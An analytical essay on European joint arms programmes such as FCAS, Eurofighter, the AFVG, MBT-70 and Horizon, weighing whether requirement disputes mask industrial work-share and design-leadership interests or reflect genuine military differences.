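# Industrial Leadership and Work-Share as Hidden Stakes in Disputes over Weapons Requirements

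## How joint weapons programmes divide design, work and cost

France and Germany launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017, and Spain later joined, to develop a fighter jet along with drones and a network to link them. *Merz questions German need for future manned fighter jet amid FCAS trouble* (Siebold, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, cast doubt on the jet because France needed an aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons and land on a carrier, and Germany did not. In *Taking the Pulse* (Momtaz, 2026), Élie Tenenbaum of the French Institute of International Relations called the remark mostly an excuse. Berlin had known of both French needs since 2017, and he thought the real trouble was how to share the work among national firms. In the same article, Pia Fuhrhop of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs put disagreement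 over essential military requirements first. In June, Merz and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, agreed to stop the project, according to *Merz und Macron beenden Zusammenarbeit an Kampfjet-Projekt* (taz, 2026).

A requirement is a formal statement of a property a weapon must have, such as a certain range or weight, or the ability to land on a ship. States that design a weapon together have to agree on one set of requirements or a few variants of it. They often disagree, and sometimes a partner leaves. Many researchers who study European arms cooperation hold the pretext claim, that these disputes are really about who leads the design, whose firms get the work and who may export the weapon. The claim is hard for outsiders to judge because officials settle the military and industrial questions in the same talks and often in the same documents.

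### Why states develop weapons together

A government that wants a new weapon can import it, build a foreign design under licence, develop it with other states or develop it alone. In *The European armaments industry at the crossroads* (1990), Moravcsik put the options in that order because each step brings more independence and, for a country without large exports, a higher price per weapon. European governments still paid a good deal for independence. In the second half of the 1980s, France bought about 80 per cent of its major weapons from its own industry, Britain 75 per cent and West Germany 45 per cent.

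The price rises for two reasons. The first is fixed cost, which covers research, design and testing and stays the same however many aircraft the country buys. Moravcsik put it at 30 to 40 per cent of the total cost of a fighter that a single European country develops. The figure came from a French parliamentary report on the Dassault Rafale fighter and assumed 338 aircraft for France and roughly as many for export. Without the exports, the same fixed cost would be spread over about half as many aircraft, and each would cost 30 to 40 per cent more.

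The other reason is learning. Workers and managers get faster with practice, and a rule of thumb in aerospace has the unit price falling by 15 to 20 per cent each time total output doubles. If every doubling cuts the labour in an aircraft to a fraction b of what it was, the nth aircraft takes

H(n) = H(1) × n^(log₂ b)

hours. Matthews and Al-Saadi (2021), in *Organisational Complexity of the Eurofighter Typhoon Collaborative Supply Chain*, cite an estimate of b = 0.85 for the Eurofighter Typhoon, which Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain build together. Germany's share of the planned 620 aircraft was 180. On that curve the 620th aircraft needs about a quarter less labour than the 180th, which is roughly what Germany would forgo at the end of a run of its own. The real gain is smaller, since each of the four countries insisted on its own final assembly line.

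Longer production runs also explain most of the American cost advantage. Moravcsik reported that differences in run length created a cost gap of 20 to 50 per cent between American and European fighters; after correction for scale, European programmes came within 5 per cent of American ones. A firm can also lengthen its runs by exporting. Dassault sold 60 to 70 per cent of its output abroad over the decade before Moravcsik wrote, and needed to export about 40 aircraft a year to avoid radical restructuring. In 1986 and 1987 it won one new foreign order. For a firm this dependent on exports, a requirement that makes an aircraft heavier or more expensive can also affect foreign sales.

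Studies disagree on whether joint programmes deliver the savings. In 1976 a French official, Jean-Laurens Delpech, proposed that cost rises with the square root of the number of partners. Matthews and Al-Saadi apply this rule to development cost, so four partners would double the total and each would pay half of what it would have paid alone. Moravcsik found no empirical basis for the formula, and neither did Lorell and Lowell (1995) in *Pros and Cons of International Weapons Procurement Collaboration*, a study for the American defence department. In Moravcsik's data on cost and performance, joint European fighters were marginally more efficient than national ones. Lorell and Lowell concluded, on evidence they called anecdotal, that joint programmes rarely achieve the predicted savings. Both could be right, since a joint programme can match a national one and still save less than predicted.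 But Matthews and Al-Saadi also cite an estimate that joint aircraft cost up to 96 per cent more than an equivalent national one, which contradicts Moravcsik's finding.

Governments still collaborate, and *A Primer to Collaborative Defence Procurement in Europe* (Heuninckx, 2008) gives the most likely reason, which is that most European states have no other way both to influence the design of something as expensive as a fighter and to afford it. How much a state will accept in the talks then depends on what it can do if it leaves, such as building alone or joining another programme.

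### From a national requirement to a contract

States can collaborate on weapons by buying complementary ones from each other, by building a design that one of them has already finished, or through what Heuninckx calls codevelopment, where firms from the partner countries design the weapon jointly. Governments have to harmonise their requirements only in codevelopment, which European states have mostly chosen when working with one another.

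In a joint programme, the staff of each air force or army usually starts by writing a national requirement, based on the threats it expects, the missions it must carry out and the date its present equipment will wear out. The staffs then compare these requirements and draft a common staff target, a short document giving the main figures they can all accept for weight, range, engine thrust and date of entry into service. Firms carry out a feasibility study to find out whether one design can meet the target, what it would cost and which figures the staffs would have to relax. The staffs use the results to write a fuller common requirement. Meanwhile, each government says how many aircraft it means to buy, and negotiators divide the aircraft into work packages, which are parcels of design and production that they can assign to particular firms. The last steps are an agreement between the governments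 and contracts with industry, normally separate ones for development and production.

Real programmes overlap these steps and revisit them. Two features of the sequence matter for the pretext claim. First, the firms get involved before the requirement is final, and the people best able to judge whether a lighter aircraft is feasible may work for a company that is already designing one. Second, the staffs are still arguing over figures while the negotiators divide the work, so a concession on one can be traded for a concession on the other. Statistics on how joint programmes perform capture little of this. The studies of programme length that Moravcsik used count from the start of development, after the partners have harmonised their requirements, and Moravcsik conceded that joint programmes might look slower if the count began earlier.

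In older European projects, a lead nation, often France, ran the programme and placed the contracts on behalf of the rest. Later partners preferred an international agency. The Eurofighter's is NETMA, a NATO body whose steering committee must agree unanimously. NETMA deals with a company through which BAE Systems of Britain, Leonardo of Italy and the German and Spanish arms of Airbus jointly manage the aircraft.

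These four firms share the role of prime contractor, the firm that answers to the governments for the whole system and directs the other firms. A programme can instead give the role to one company, and the role itself then becomes something to compete for. It is closely tied to design authority, the right to decide how a system is built and to approve later changes. A firm with this right learns how the parts of an aircraft work together, which it needs to know to design the next one. It can also adapt the aircraft for a foreign customer with less need to ask a partner. Luis Simón of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, another of the experts in Momtaz, described control over system architecture as a key source of Dassault's advantage and said the firm was always going to find that control difficult to share with Airbus.

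Governments care how the work is divided because many of the firms are national champions, companies that a government considers too important to lose and that are often the country's only maker of a kind of weapon. New fighter programmes start only once every few decades. Moravcsik observed that a maker that loses a single large contract may not survive to compete for the next. He therefore expected that Britain and France, and increasingly West Germany, would not give a major contract to a group that excluded their own firms.

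### Juste retour, with numbers

Work-share is the share of development and production work that goes to each country's firms. Most joint programmes in Europe have set it by juste retour (French for "fair return"), the rule that a country's share of the work matches its share of the cost or of the orders. The table below uses the Eurofighter as an example. The first three columns of figures give the partners' planned orders and agreed work-shares, and the last two give the aircraft they took in the first three production batches, after cuts in 2009. The counts and work-shares come from Matthews and Al-Saadi, and the percentages of orders are calculated from the counts.

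| Country | Planned orders | Share of orders | Agreed work-share | Orders after cuts | Share of orders after cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 232 | 37.4% | 37.5% | 160 | 33.8% |
| Germany | 180 | 29.0% | 30% | 143 | 30.2% |
| Italy | 121 | 19.5% | 19.5% | 96 | 20.3% |
| Spain | 87 | 14.0% | 13% | 74 | 15.6% |
| Total | 620 | 100% | 100% | 473 | 100% |

Suppose a stage of production costs €10 billion and Britain pays €3.75 billion of it. British firms should then receive work worth the same amount. If they have received €4 billion by the end of the contract period, Britain is €250 million ahead, and NETMA evens this out by moving cash or further work between the partners. In effect, each government pays its own industry, and little money has to cross a border.

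The partners kept their shares of the work when they cut their orders. Britain took about 34 per cent of the aircraft in those batches and 37.5 per cent of the work, while Spain took nearly 16 per cent of the aircraft and 13 per cent of the work. When work shares don't shrink with orders, a government has a reason to announce a large order early and trim it later.

The rule also raises costs. During development the British firm GEC offered to build the flight control system alone. Its bid met the technical requirements and was far cheaper than the rival bid, but work-share obligations ruled it out and the job went to a consortium. Matthews and Al-Saadi cite an estimate that rigid juste retour adds 33 to 100 per cent to the cost of a joint programme.

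Work-share percentages do not specify which work each country gets. On the Eurofighter, BAE Systems makes the forward fuselage, Airbus in Germany the centre fuselage, Leonardo the left wing and Airbus in Spain the right wing. The programme also has 42 higher-level "system design responsibilities", each covering the design of one system, such as communications. These are the nearest thing on the programme to design authority, and Matthews and Al-Saadi report that the partners regard them as the "crown jewels". BAE Systems holds 21 of the 42, or half, on a work-share of 37.5 per cent. Airbus in Germany holds seven, or a sixth, on a work-share of 30 per cent. The comparison is rough because it counts minor and major systems equally. Still, a country can receive all the work, by value, that it is due under juste retour and have little of the design leadership.

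Britain, France, Germany and Italy tried to loosen the rule of juste retour when they founded OCCAR, a European agency that manages joint arms programmes. In the 1998 treaty, which appears in the UK Government's *Convention on the Establishment of the Organisation for Joint Armament Cooperation* (2007), they gave up calculating juste retour programme by programme. They agreed instead to seek a balance across many programmes and years, and generally to award contracts to the most competitive bidder.

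A country might pay €3 billion towards a helicopter and €3 billion towards a missile. Under the older rule, its firms must receive €3 billion of work on each. Under OCCAR's "global balance", they can receive €2 billion on the helicopter, where a partner's firms are better, and €4 billion on the missile. For the first three years, the treaty required OCCAR's board, on which the member states sit, to act if a country's firms received orders worth less than 66 per cent of its contribution to a programme, or if the imbalance over all programmes passed 4 per cent. The €2 billion of helicopter work, about 67 per cent of the country's contribution, would just have met the first threshold. Today, according to OCCAR's *Policies & Methods*, the agency's staff record the balance and the board considers what action to take, "if any".

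Under this arrangement, a government accepts a loss now in return for a later gain, which may not help its national champion. Missile contracts, for example, do not keep a team of fighter designers together. Giorgi (2026), in *European Programmes, National Views*, examined how global balance fared on the A400M, a military transport aircraft and OCCAR's flagship project. The case study suggests that states' practices limit how far the rule applies, and Giorgi warns that a preference for short-term national interests may undermine the long-term balance.

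### Three strengths of the pretext claim

Moravcsik argued early on that disagreement over which firms should go on designing and producing arms had, more than any other issue, "thwarted agreement" on the large European projects then under discussion. Military and geopolitical differences might have blocked talks in the 1950s and 1960s, but Moravcsik held that the common factor in later failures was pressure from interest groups and officials to protect national industry and keep the freedom to export. The argument drew on interviews and case studies.

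People make this claim in three versions, which later sections test separately. In the weakest, the armed forces do want different weapons, and firms with something to gain make the difference harder to bridge. In the middle version, industrial interests determine how the disputes end. Partners compromise on weight or range if they are content with their share of leadership and work, and otherwise conclude that the gap is too wide. In the strongest version, officials or firms invent the stated requirements to serve an industrial aim and would drop them if the aim were met some other way.

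Moravcsik's evidence bears mainly on the middle version, since it concerns why talks failed and not whether the military staffs believed their own figures. The same is largely true of the comments on Merz. The "excuse" Tenenbaum described was a real French need, which was nine years old. In DW's *Faltering fighter jet deal casts doubt on EU defense plans* (2026), Samuel Faure of Sciences Po, a university in Paris, argued that differing requirements are never insurmountable unless political leaders decide they are. Neither analyst said that anyone had invented the requirements.

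Lorell and Lowell, drawing on twenty years of case studies at the research organisation RAND, found that incompatible performance requirements and timetables often created winners and losers among the partners, and that countries frequently pulled out early as a result. On this plainer account, which conflicts with all three versions, a state that says it is leaving because it needs a different aircraft may be telling the truth.

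## The case that requirement disputes serve industrial interests

People who doubt a government's military reasons for leaving a joint programme can point to how European governments buy weapons in general. Officials defend buying at home on military grounds, such as the ability to repair and replace equipment in wartime. Moravcsik judged such concerns "rarely of decisive importance" and reported that governments kept only short lists of equipment they had to buy at home purely for national security. Politicians cared more about jobs, technology, exports and the balance of payments. Governments that treat buying weapons as industrial policy would be unlikely to stop doing so when negotiating a joint requirement.

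Later historical work reaches a similar conclusion. Hayward's *Britain and the Political Economy of European Military Aerospace Collaboration, 1960–2023* draws on British government archives and describes joint programmes as a mixture of military interests and, "perhaps often more decisively", industrial and technological ones. Even Lorell and Lowell, who take requirement conflicts at face value, wrote that economic and political motives had always tended to outweigh military ones in European collaboration. On the Tornado, a strike aircraft that Britain, West Germany and Italy built together, the German government insisted that its firms develop the fuselage section holding the movable wings. British firms knew more about this work, and the Germans wanted to learn it.

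### How a requirement can favour a firm

The link between a military figure and a firm's fortunes is easiest to see in the engine. A fighter's agility depends partly on the ratio of its thrust to its weight. If an air force insists on a ratio of at least r, an aircraft with total thrust T can have a mass of no more than

m = T / (r × g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. Suppose one country already makes an engine with 75 kilonewtons of thrust, and the staffs want a twin-engined fighter with a ratio of 1.1. Two of these engines can support an aircraft of about 13.9 tonnes. Then a partner asks for more range, which means more fuel and a larger airframe, and the design grows to 15 tonnes. Each engine now has to deliver about 81 kilonewtons, so the existing one no longer qualifies. The staffs were arguing about range, but for 600 aircraft the outcome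 decides who sells at least 1,200 engines.

A demonstrator, an aircraft built to prove a design before anyone orders it, can also give its maker a stake in the requirement. The maker has relevant test data and a strong argument for design authority if the partners agree on a similar weight and size, but loses most of that lead if they settle on a much heavier aircraft.

Countries also differ in how far they write requirements with foreign customers in mind. According to Hayward, the Royal Air Force and the British defence ministry tended to ignore export prospects, while the French tended to put wider sales first. In a 2014 comparison of French and British decisions on combat aircraft, the political scientists Marc DeVore and Moritz Weiss report that Dassault exported 1,717 of the 2,841 combat aircraft it produced between 1960 and 1995, or 60 per cent. The share was 66 per cent for the Mirage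 III and V, 63 per cent for the Mirage F1 and 50 per cent for the Mirage 2000. Britain's three joint combat aircraft, the Jaguar, Tornado and Eurofighter, had 387 exports in total, 26 per cent of all orders.

DeVore and Weiss conclude that Dassault was right to bet on light fighters. The figures can't separate the effect of weight from French export policy or the advantage of not having to consult a partner about a sale. But a firm that believed in light fighters had a commercial reason to resist a heavy one, whatever its country's air force thought.

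The Jaguar, a light attack aircraft that Britain and France developed from 1965, shows what can happen when a partner also has its own product to sell. Breguet, the French firm that led the airframe design, later merged with Dassault, which was selling the Mirage F1. Ten foreign customers bought 457 F1s, while four bought 192 Jaguars. DeVore and Weiss report that the British partner negotiated all four Jaguar contracts against stiff French opposition.

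A new requirement can also keep an existing product on the market longer. In 1980 the United States and three European allies agreed that the Americans would develop a medium-range air-to-air missile and the Europeans a short-range one, and that each side would buy the other's. Two years later, Lorell and Lowell report, the Americans ruled that the European missile must fit the unmodified launch rails of two existing American missiles. The Europeans offered an adapter, but it added more weight than the Americans would accept. West Germany left in 1988. By 1995 the American medium-range missile was selling well, and the US Air Force looked likely to choose an upgrade of its own short-range Sidewinder over the European weapon. Lorell and Lowell attribute this to changing American needs and do not accuse anyone of sabotage. An air force does save money by keeping its launch rails, but requiring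 new equipment to fit existing equipment still tends to help the existing equipment's maker.

Governments can also use a requirement, even a genuine one, to justify leaving a joint programme. If a government says that its navy needs a lighter aircraft, its partners will find it hard to argue, since each state judges its own defence needs. If it says instead that its firms want more work, the partners can offer them more, and voters may ask why they should give up a cheaper aircraft to fill a company's order book.

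### Which firms can block a programme

Moravcsik's examples of industrial pressure include France's withdrawal from the European fighter in 1985, West Germany's withdrawal from a Franco-German tank and Britain's decision to produce the Challenger tank. He called opposition from industrialists and industrial-policy officials the largest obstacle to past collaboration. He gave a joint research centre at Saint-Louis much of the credit for steady Franco-German collaboration on anti-tank weapons, arguing that such long-term research gradually weakened that opposition.

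An executive at the French missile maker Matra estimated that the French arms industry alone had 60,000 more jobs than it needed, so governments that agreed on one European design were also partly deciding where jobs would go.

Moravcsik also describes a quarrel inside France over the Rafale. The air force wanted the navy to help pay for a carrier version, but the navy wanted to buy the American F-18. The navy needed an aircraft that could land on its ships but did not think it had to be French. A government can therefore state a real requirement and still choose, for industrial or political reasons, which aircraft will meet it.

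Moravcsik returned to the subject in a 1993 chapter, *Armaments Among Allies*, on European collaboration between 1975 and 1985. DeVore and Weiss class its explanation as liberal, meaning that governments pursue what the most powerful domestic groups want. They object that such explanations do not easily account for cases where the most powerful group loses, like those they found in Britain.

Their own explanation is based on how each country organises its economy. In France, they argue, senior officials and company managers belong to the same small networks, and a large contractor can use these ties to veto government decisions it dislikes. Émile Blanc, a senior official in the French arms procurement agency, had attended the same two engineering schools as Serge Dassault, who succeeded his father Marcel as head of the firm. Blanc later ran Snecma, the state-owned maker of jet engines. British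 firms had more distant ties to their government. They lobbied for promising national designs, but ministers who preferred a joint project could overrule them.

British policy in the mid-1960s fits this account. The Labour government cancelled three large national aircraft projects within months of taking office. Hayward writes that after an official inquiry produced the Plowden Report in 1965, the government declared that Britain should never again build large and complex aircraft alone.

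The French half of the argument is harder to test because Dassault was so dominant that the effect of the French system is hard to separate from that of one unusually successful company. The veto also had limits. Lorell and Lowell note that France stayed in the Jaguar programme although it was unhappy with the aircraft. Dassault did work with a German firm on the Alpha Jet, a trainer and light attack aircraft, in a programme where French interests prevailed. Dassault seems to have objected to junior status more than to collaboration.

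If DeVore and Weiss are right, a French firm has little need for a military excuse at home, because it can work through people it knows. The excuse becomes useful when the French government has to explain itself to its partners.

### The Anglo-French swing-wing aircraft

Several of these interests were at stake in the Anglo-French Variable Geometry aircraft, or AFVG, which the two governments launched in May 1965 and France abandoned in June 1967. Samuel Hollins, a historian of aerospace collaboration, recounts the project in History Today. Britain's Labour government had just cancelled the TSR-2 strike aircraft, which would have cost at least £4.8 million apiece, against £2.1 million for the American F-111. It ordered only 50 F-111s and turned to France for the rest, to avoid depending entirely on the United States. The two governments signed a memorandum covering both the Jaguar and the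 AFVG. The AFVG's wings were to sweep back for high speed and forward for extra lift at low speed. This was supposed to let one aircraft serve Britain as a long-range strike and reconnaissance aircraft and France as a carrier-based strike aircraft.

Breguet led the airframe work on the Jaguar, and Rolls-Royce led the engine work. The British government assumed that the AFVG would reverse these national roles, with the British Aircraft Corporation (BAC) leading on the airframe and Snecma on the engine. On that assumption, the 1966 British defence white paper called the AFVG the core of the country's long-term aircraft programme, but the French government had not settled the matter.

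The Spectator's *After the AFVG* (1967) put the design leader's share of the work on an airframe or engine at about 60 per cent, and considered leadership on the airframe much more prestigious. French firms already led the design of the airframes for the Jaguar and the supersonic airliner Concorde.

Early in 1967 Solly Zuckerman, the prime minister's chief scientific adviser, sounded out people in the industry. Paul Willert of Rolls-Royce told him that neither Marcel Dassault nor his company was inclined to cooperate "on anything like level terms". René Lucien, the president of the French equipment firm Messier, thought the project would fail if BAC demanded the airframe. He credited President de Gaulle with keeping it alive so far.

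Meanwhile the requirement kept changing. Britain had first wanted the AFVG as an interceptor, then decided to buy American Phantoms for that job and made the AFVG a strike aircraft. In May 1967, Hollins writes, France asked for higher performance, which raised the projected development and unit costs by 20 per cent. British officials assumed the French wanted to set the AFVG apart from the Mirage F1, which France was buying from Dassault at the same time. Britain cautiously accepted the higher figures on condition that France confirm BAC's leadership.

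This is the closest example here of a requirement shaped to benefit a firm, and the evidence for it is a guess by British officials. The guess also fits two opposite intentions. Higher performance made the AFVG more expensive and so easier to cancel, but it also helped French ministers explain why the country needed both aircraft, which would have helped the AFVG survive.

By 16 June France was seeking to cut £150 million from military spending for 1968 to 1970. The French defence minister, Pierre Messmer, told his British counterpart, Denis Healey, that the cuts would probably be fatal to the project. Hollins dates France's withdrawal to 19 June. Two days later, however, Healey told Parliament that he had received no such message from the French government (Hansard, 1967). He said that about two months earlier he and Messmer had agreed on cost, specification and the division of work, subject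 to their governments' approval.

Healey announced the end of the project on 5 July. A joint communiqué attributed France's decision to withdraw to "purely financial considerations". According to Hansard, Healey insisted that the two sides had fully agreed on the specification and the costs. France had first warned him of money problems in May 1966, more than a year before it left.

The AFVG is therefore an awkward example for the pretext claim. France cited its budget when it left, not a requirement, so if the government was protecting Dassault, the budget was its pretext. The budget problem was probably also real. Lorell and Lowell found that the Jaguar's cost to France grew by 309 per cent between 1965 and 1970, and that this growth alone exceeded the total cost of any other French tactical aircraft programme, although some of it presumably came after France had left the AFVG.

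Suspicion in London still fell on Dassault. In September Messmer said publicly that the firm was developing its own swing-wing aircraft, the Mirage G, which first flew in November. DeVore and Weiss hold that this aircraft motivated the French withdrawal. Messmer had privately assured Healey that France would pay only for prototypes, and he kept his word. Dassault built three aircraft of the Mirage G family, and none went into production. The French air force instead got the smaller and more conventional Mirage F1.

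DeVore and Weiss link this outcome to a complaint by General Paul Stehlin, whom they describe as the air force's embittered chief of staff. He said French procurement usually followed from "the desire to create and support an important industry", with the weapons' military value coming second. The complaint carries weight because it came from the customer's side. But Stehlin had left the post before the AFVG began, and he was talking about French procurement in general. Lorell and Lowell report that he also criticized the joint alternative, calling the Jaguar "our most costly and ill-conceived aircraft" in 1973.

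The British cared about leadership just as much as the French. After the collapse, they might have kept a joint project going by accepting a junior role for BAC on a version of the Mirage G. History Today reports that the defence ministry advised that this would be "a shocking climb-down". Britain later developed the Tornado with West Germany and Italy.

Industrial rivalry probably explains why the AFVG had so few defenders in France when money ran short, but it does not show that the two air forces wanted the same aircraft. The Spectator wrote at the time that their requirements differed enough to have raised development costs enormously.

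### Why a motive is not enough

Governments can also favour their own industry without disputing requirements. In 2003 Airbus chose an engine for the A400M transport from a European consortium that included Rolls-Royce and Snecma over one from Pratt & Whitney Canada. Because both engines were competing for the same aircraft, a government that wanted the work to stay in Europe could press for the European engine without seeking changes to the aircraft's range or payload. The decision is evidence that industrial interests matter in joint programmes, as Hayward also found for engine suppliers in general, but it does little to show whether governments disguise those interests as military needs.

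The usual objection to the pretext claim is that a stated need can be real even when someone stands to gain from it. Almost any figure in a requirement helps one firm and hurts another, so a critic who looks for a beneficiary will nearly always find one. An aircraft has to be light enough for the carrier it lands on, whoever builds it, and an air force with a small budget may want a cheap, light fighter for the same reason Dassault's foreign customers did.

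A close match between a requirement and a national product can also have an innocent origin. Dassault had designed fighters for the French air force for decades, and its engineers and the air staff had learned from the same aircraft. A French requirement would probably have matched a Dassault aircraft even if nobody from the firm had seen a draft.

Supporters can answer that only the strongest version of the claim needs the requirement to be false. The middle version needs only that the government would have compromised on the requirement if its firm had received the lead. The best evidence for that would be a military demand that softened when the industrial offer improved. DeVore and Weiss's archives, like Moravcsik's interviews, are better evidence of who influenced the decision to leave than of who set the weight and the range. The AFVG talks include one clear case of a government tying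 a military specification to an industrial condition. Britain accepted the more expensive French specification on condition that BAC lead the design.

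## The case that military requirements really differ

Two allies can face the same enemy and still need different weapons, because their forces may fight on different terrain or by different methods. A new weapon also has to work with the equipment each country already owns, and one country's old weapons may wear out ten years before the other's. On this view, partners leave a joint programme because the only design they can agree on would serve each of them badly.

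The RAND study *Collaborative Development of Main Battle Tanks* (McNaugher, 1981) gives three reasons why an army finds it hard to change a settled requirement. The requirement follows from the army's doctrine, its established ideas about how to fight, so a change to the tank may force changes to the vehicles that fight beside it. Officers have bargained hard over the figures within their own service and do not want to start again. And soldiers will risk their lives in the weapon. All three reasons would apply whichever firm built the weapon.

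### What carrier landings and range do to an aircraft

The pilot of a land-based fighter raises the nose just before touchdown to slow the descent. A carrier pilot has to catch a wire with a hook at one spot on a short deck, and so keeps descending until the wheels hit. If the undercarriage legs compress by a distance d while they stop a descent at speed v, the average deceleration is

a = v² / (2d)

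In round numbers, an aircraft might descend at 3 metres per second onto a runway and 6 onto a carrier, with 0.4 metres of travel in its landing-gear legs. It then decelerates at about 11 metres per second squared on the runway and 45 on the carrier. Doubling the speed quadruples the load, which the legs and the frames they are attached to must bear. The same formula applies to the arrester hook. An aircraft that stops from 65 metres per second within 100 metres decelerates at more than twice the acceleration of gravity, and the whole pull passes through the rear fuselage. On ships with catapults, the launch puts a similar load on the nose leg.

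The stronger parts add weight, and the weight multiplies. Suppose that structure and engines make up a fraction s of a fighter's mass and fuel a fraction f, and that everything else (weapons, radar, pilot) has a fixed mass E. The total mass is then

m = E / (1 − s − f)

With E at 3 tonnes, s at 0.5 and f at 0.3, the aircraft has a mass of 15 tonnes. If the hook and the reinforcement add half a tonne to E, its mass rises to 17.5 tonnes, because a heavier aircraft needs more fuel to fly as far, larger engines to stay as agile and a larger structure to hold them. At the thrust-to-weight ratio of 1.1 used earlier, each of the two engines would have to deliver 94 kilonewtons instead of 81.

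Range has a similar effect. It is roughly proportional to −ln(1 − f), where f is the fuel fraction, so 10 per cent more range raises f from 0.30 to about 0.325 and the weight of the original aircraft from 15 tonnes to about 17. A fighter with both the carrier equipment and the extra range would weigh nearly 20 tonnes, a third more than the original. It would also cost more, because there is more aircraft to build and a larger engine to develop.

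The designers could keep the aircraft the same size and take the half tonne out of its 4.5 tonnes of fuel, but the partner without a carrier would then lose range to carry a hook it will never use. They could also build two versions, but the more the two differ, the less the partners save by sharing them. A carrier's lifts and arresting wires also limit how heavy an aircraft can be. Carrier needs came up both in the weight dispute of 1984 and in the quarrel over FCAS.

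### The MBT-70

In August 1963 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and the West German defence minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, agreed to develop one tank, the MBT-70, for both armies. There was a good case for this because, as Defense Media Network notes, the two armies faced the same threat in the same theatre.

The US and West German armies planned to fight differently. According to McNaugher, the US Army expected to fight at ranges of 2,000 to 3,000 metres, where the tank guns of the time often missed, so it wanted the Shillelagh, a missile that the gunner steered by keeping the sights on the target. It relied on thick armour for protection and worried little about weight, accepting a limit of 60 tons. The West German army expected to fight at about 1,000 metres or less, where an ordinary gun was accurate enough, and to survive by moving quickly, including on minor roads. Many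 bridges on those roads could carry only about 50 tons.

The two armies' existing tanks reflected these ideas. The American M60A1 weighed 48 tonnes and had 13 horsepower per ton, while the German Leopard I weighed 40 tonnes and had 21. The Germans also wanted to shield the crew from nuclear radiation, but American experts thought armour could do little to improve that protection.

The timetables did not match either. The US Army had hoped for a new tank by about 1965 and reluctantly accepted production at the end of 1969. German units received their first Leopards in 1965 and would not need a successor for another ten years.

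The two programme managers, one from each country, had equal authority. To avoid endless argument, they hired Lockheed to simulate battles between possible designs, hoping the study would act as an "impartial referee". Lockheed endorsed several designs, each close to what one of the armies already preferred. The negotiators then settled many of their differences by including both sides' demands. The tank would fire the American missile and a conventional round from the same 152-millimetre tube. An automatic loader would replace the fourth crew member, and the other three would sit in the turret, inside a protective capsule. McNaugher judged the result more complex and riskier than what either army would have chosen alone.

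The estimated development cost rose from $80–100 million in 1963 to $138 million in 1965 and $300 million in 1968. The missile system proved hard to stabilise, and the cases of its conventional rounds did not always burn up before the breech opened. When prototypes appeared, they were too heavy and too wide for the German bridges. By then Germany was developing its own gun and engine as alternatives. It announced a separate tank in April 1969, and the joint programme ended in January 1970. The Americans tried to simplify what was left, but the army still put the price at $850,000 to $1 million per tank, and Congress cancelled the project in December 1971.

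Industrial interests were present here too. German engineers kept the rights to their inventions even on government contracts, and each German firm arrived with a requirement built around its own patents. The US Army was attached to components it had been developing for years. But the usual industrial explanation for leaving a partnership fits this case badly. Germany had an equal share of the leadership and more components to develop than the United States, and Congress cancelled a US tank on which General Motors was the prime contractor. German firms did gain a complete tank to design when the partnership ended, which may have made leaving easier.

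An army can hold firmly to a requirement and later give it up, which counts against treating military needs as fixed. The US Army regarded the Shillelagh missile as indispensable in 1963. By the time Congress cancelled the tank, influential armour officers had begun to doubt that tanks should carry missiles at all, and in 1978 the army chose the German 120-millimetre gun for later versions of its next tank. On McNaugher's account, the officers changed their minds because gun ammunition had improved and the missile was costly and unreliable, not because American industry had received a better offer.

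### The Horizon frigate

Between 1985 and 1989 eight NATO states tried and failed to design a common frigate. *Providing Anti-Air Warfare Capability* (2009), a report by Britain's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office, attributed the failure to different national requirements, budgets and timescales. Britain, France and Italy then began a smaller project, Horizon, to build a frigate that could defend against aircraft and missiles. Their chiefs of naval staff signed a joint requirement in December 1992.

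*Project Horizon Design Management in a Multinational Environment* (van Griethuysen and Juliot, 1996), by two members of the project's joint office, explains how they meant to avoid repeating the earlier failure. They blamed that failure partly on the number of national variants, which had cancelled out the savings from sharing costs. Horizon would have seven approved variants, mostly to fit equipment the navies already had, such as helicopters and torpedoes. A country that wanted another would need permission from the most senior officials and would have to pay for it.

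*A New Type of Collaboration* (van Griethuysen and Juliot, 1994), an earlier article from the same office, illustrates how many small differences remained. The British wanted a shop on board, the French a large bakery and the Italians a pizza oven. The designers solved that by fixing the total space and letting each navy divide it up. Differences over machinery were harder to resolve. For one propulsion design, each country proposed a different way of converting high voltage to low. The three saw the same risks in each method but weighed them according to their own navies' experience, so one navy could consider a method dangerous that another found perfectly acceptable.

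Accounts disagree about what the main military difference was. *Horizon Common New Generation Frigate* (Antill, 2001) gives a common version, in which the Royal Navy wanted area defence, which protects other ships as well, while the French and Italians wanted point defence, which protects only the ship itself. An Italian naval officer writing for the U.S. Naval Institute (1995), four years before the split, described the needs almost the other way round. In his account, the British wanted "local" area defence, to cover nearby ships that had no anti-aircraft weapons, and the French and Italians wanted a ship that could defend a whole naval group. The contrast between area and point defence is probably too simple, because the joint requirement also included area defence, and France needed escorts for its new aircraft carrier, which point defence alone would not have protected.

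The difference over radar is better documented. The same officer reported that the Royal Navy preferred a British radar, Sampson, to the Empar radar planned for the ship, and the National Audit Office describes Sampson as the more powerful of the two. Radar can affect the size of the whole ship. Because the earth curves, a radar h metres above the sea can detect a missile flying at height t from a distance of roughly

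D = 4.1 × (√h + √t)

kilometres. Against a missile 5 metres above the waves, a radar at 20 metres has a range of about 27 kilometres and one at 35 metres about 33. If the missile flies at 300 metres per second, the higher radar gives the crew some 20 seconds more to respond, which matters a good deal when they have to protect another ship several kilometres away. But a heavy radar on a tall mast makes a ship top-heavy unless the hull is larger. According to Defense Industry Daily's *DDG Type 45*, Britain explained its departure by its need for a larger ship, wider air defence and a British combat management system. The destroyer it went on to build, the Type 45, displaces about 7,350 tonnes and carries Sampson. The French and Italian Horizon frigates displace 6,600.

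Britain required less than its partners in some areas. Robert Walmsley, the British procurement chief, wrote in a letter printed in Hansard (2000) that parts of the partners' design were "superfluous to UK requirements". He expected an electronic warfare system for a national ship to cost about a third as much as Horizon's. A ship with both the radar Britain wanted and the electronic warfare system planned for Horizon would have been expensive for the same reason as the MBT-70.

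Official accounts of the break nevertheless put industry and cost first. The National Audit Office noted that each navy had different requirements, but said Britain left in 1999 because the cost was unacceptable and the firms could not agree on a structure for the prime contractor. The auditors had listed requirements as a cause of the earlier frigate's failure, but did not list them for Horizon. British ministers disputed that Britain had left at all, maintaining in a parliamentary answer in Hansard that the three countries had agreed to end the programme together.

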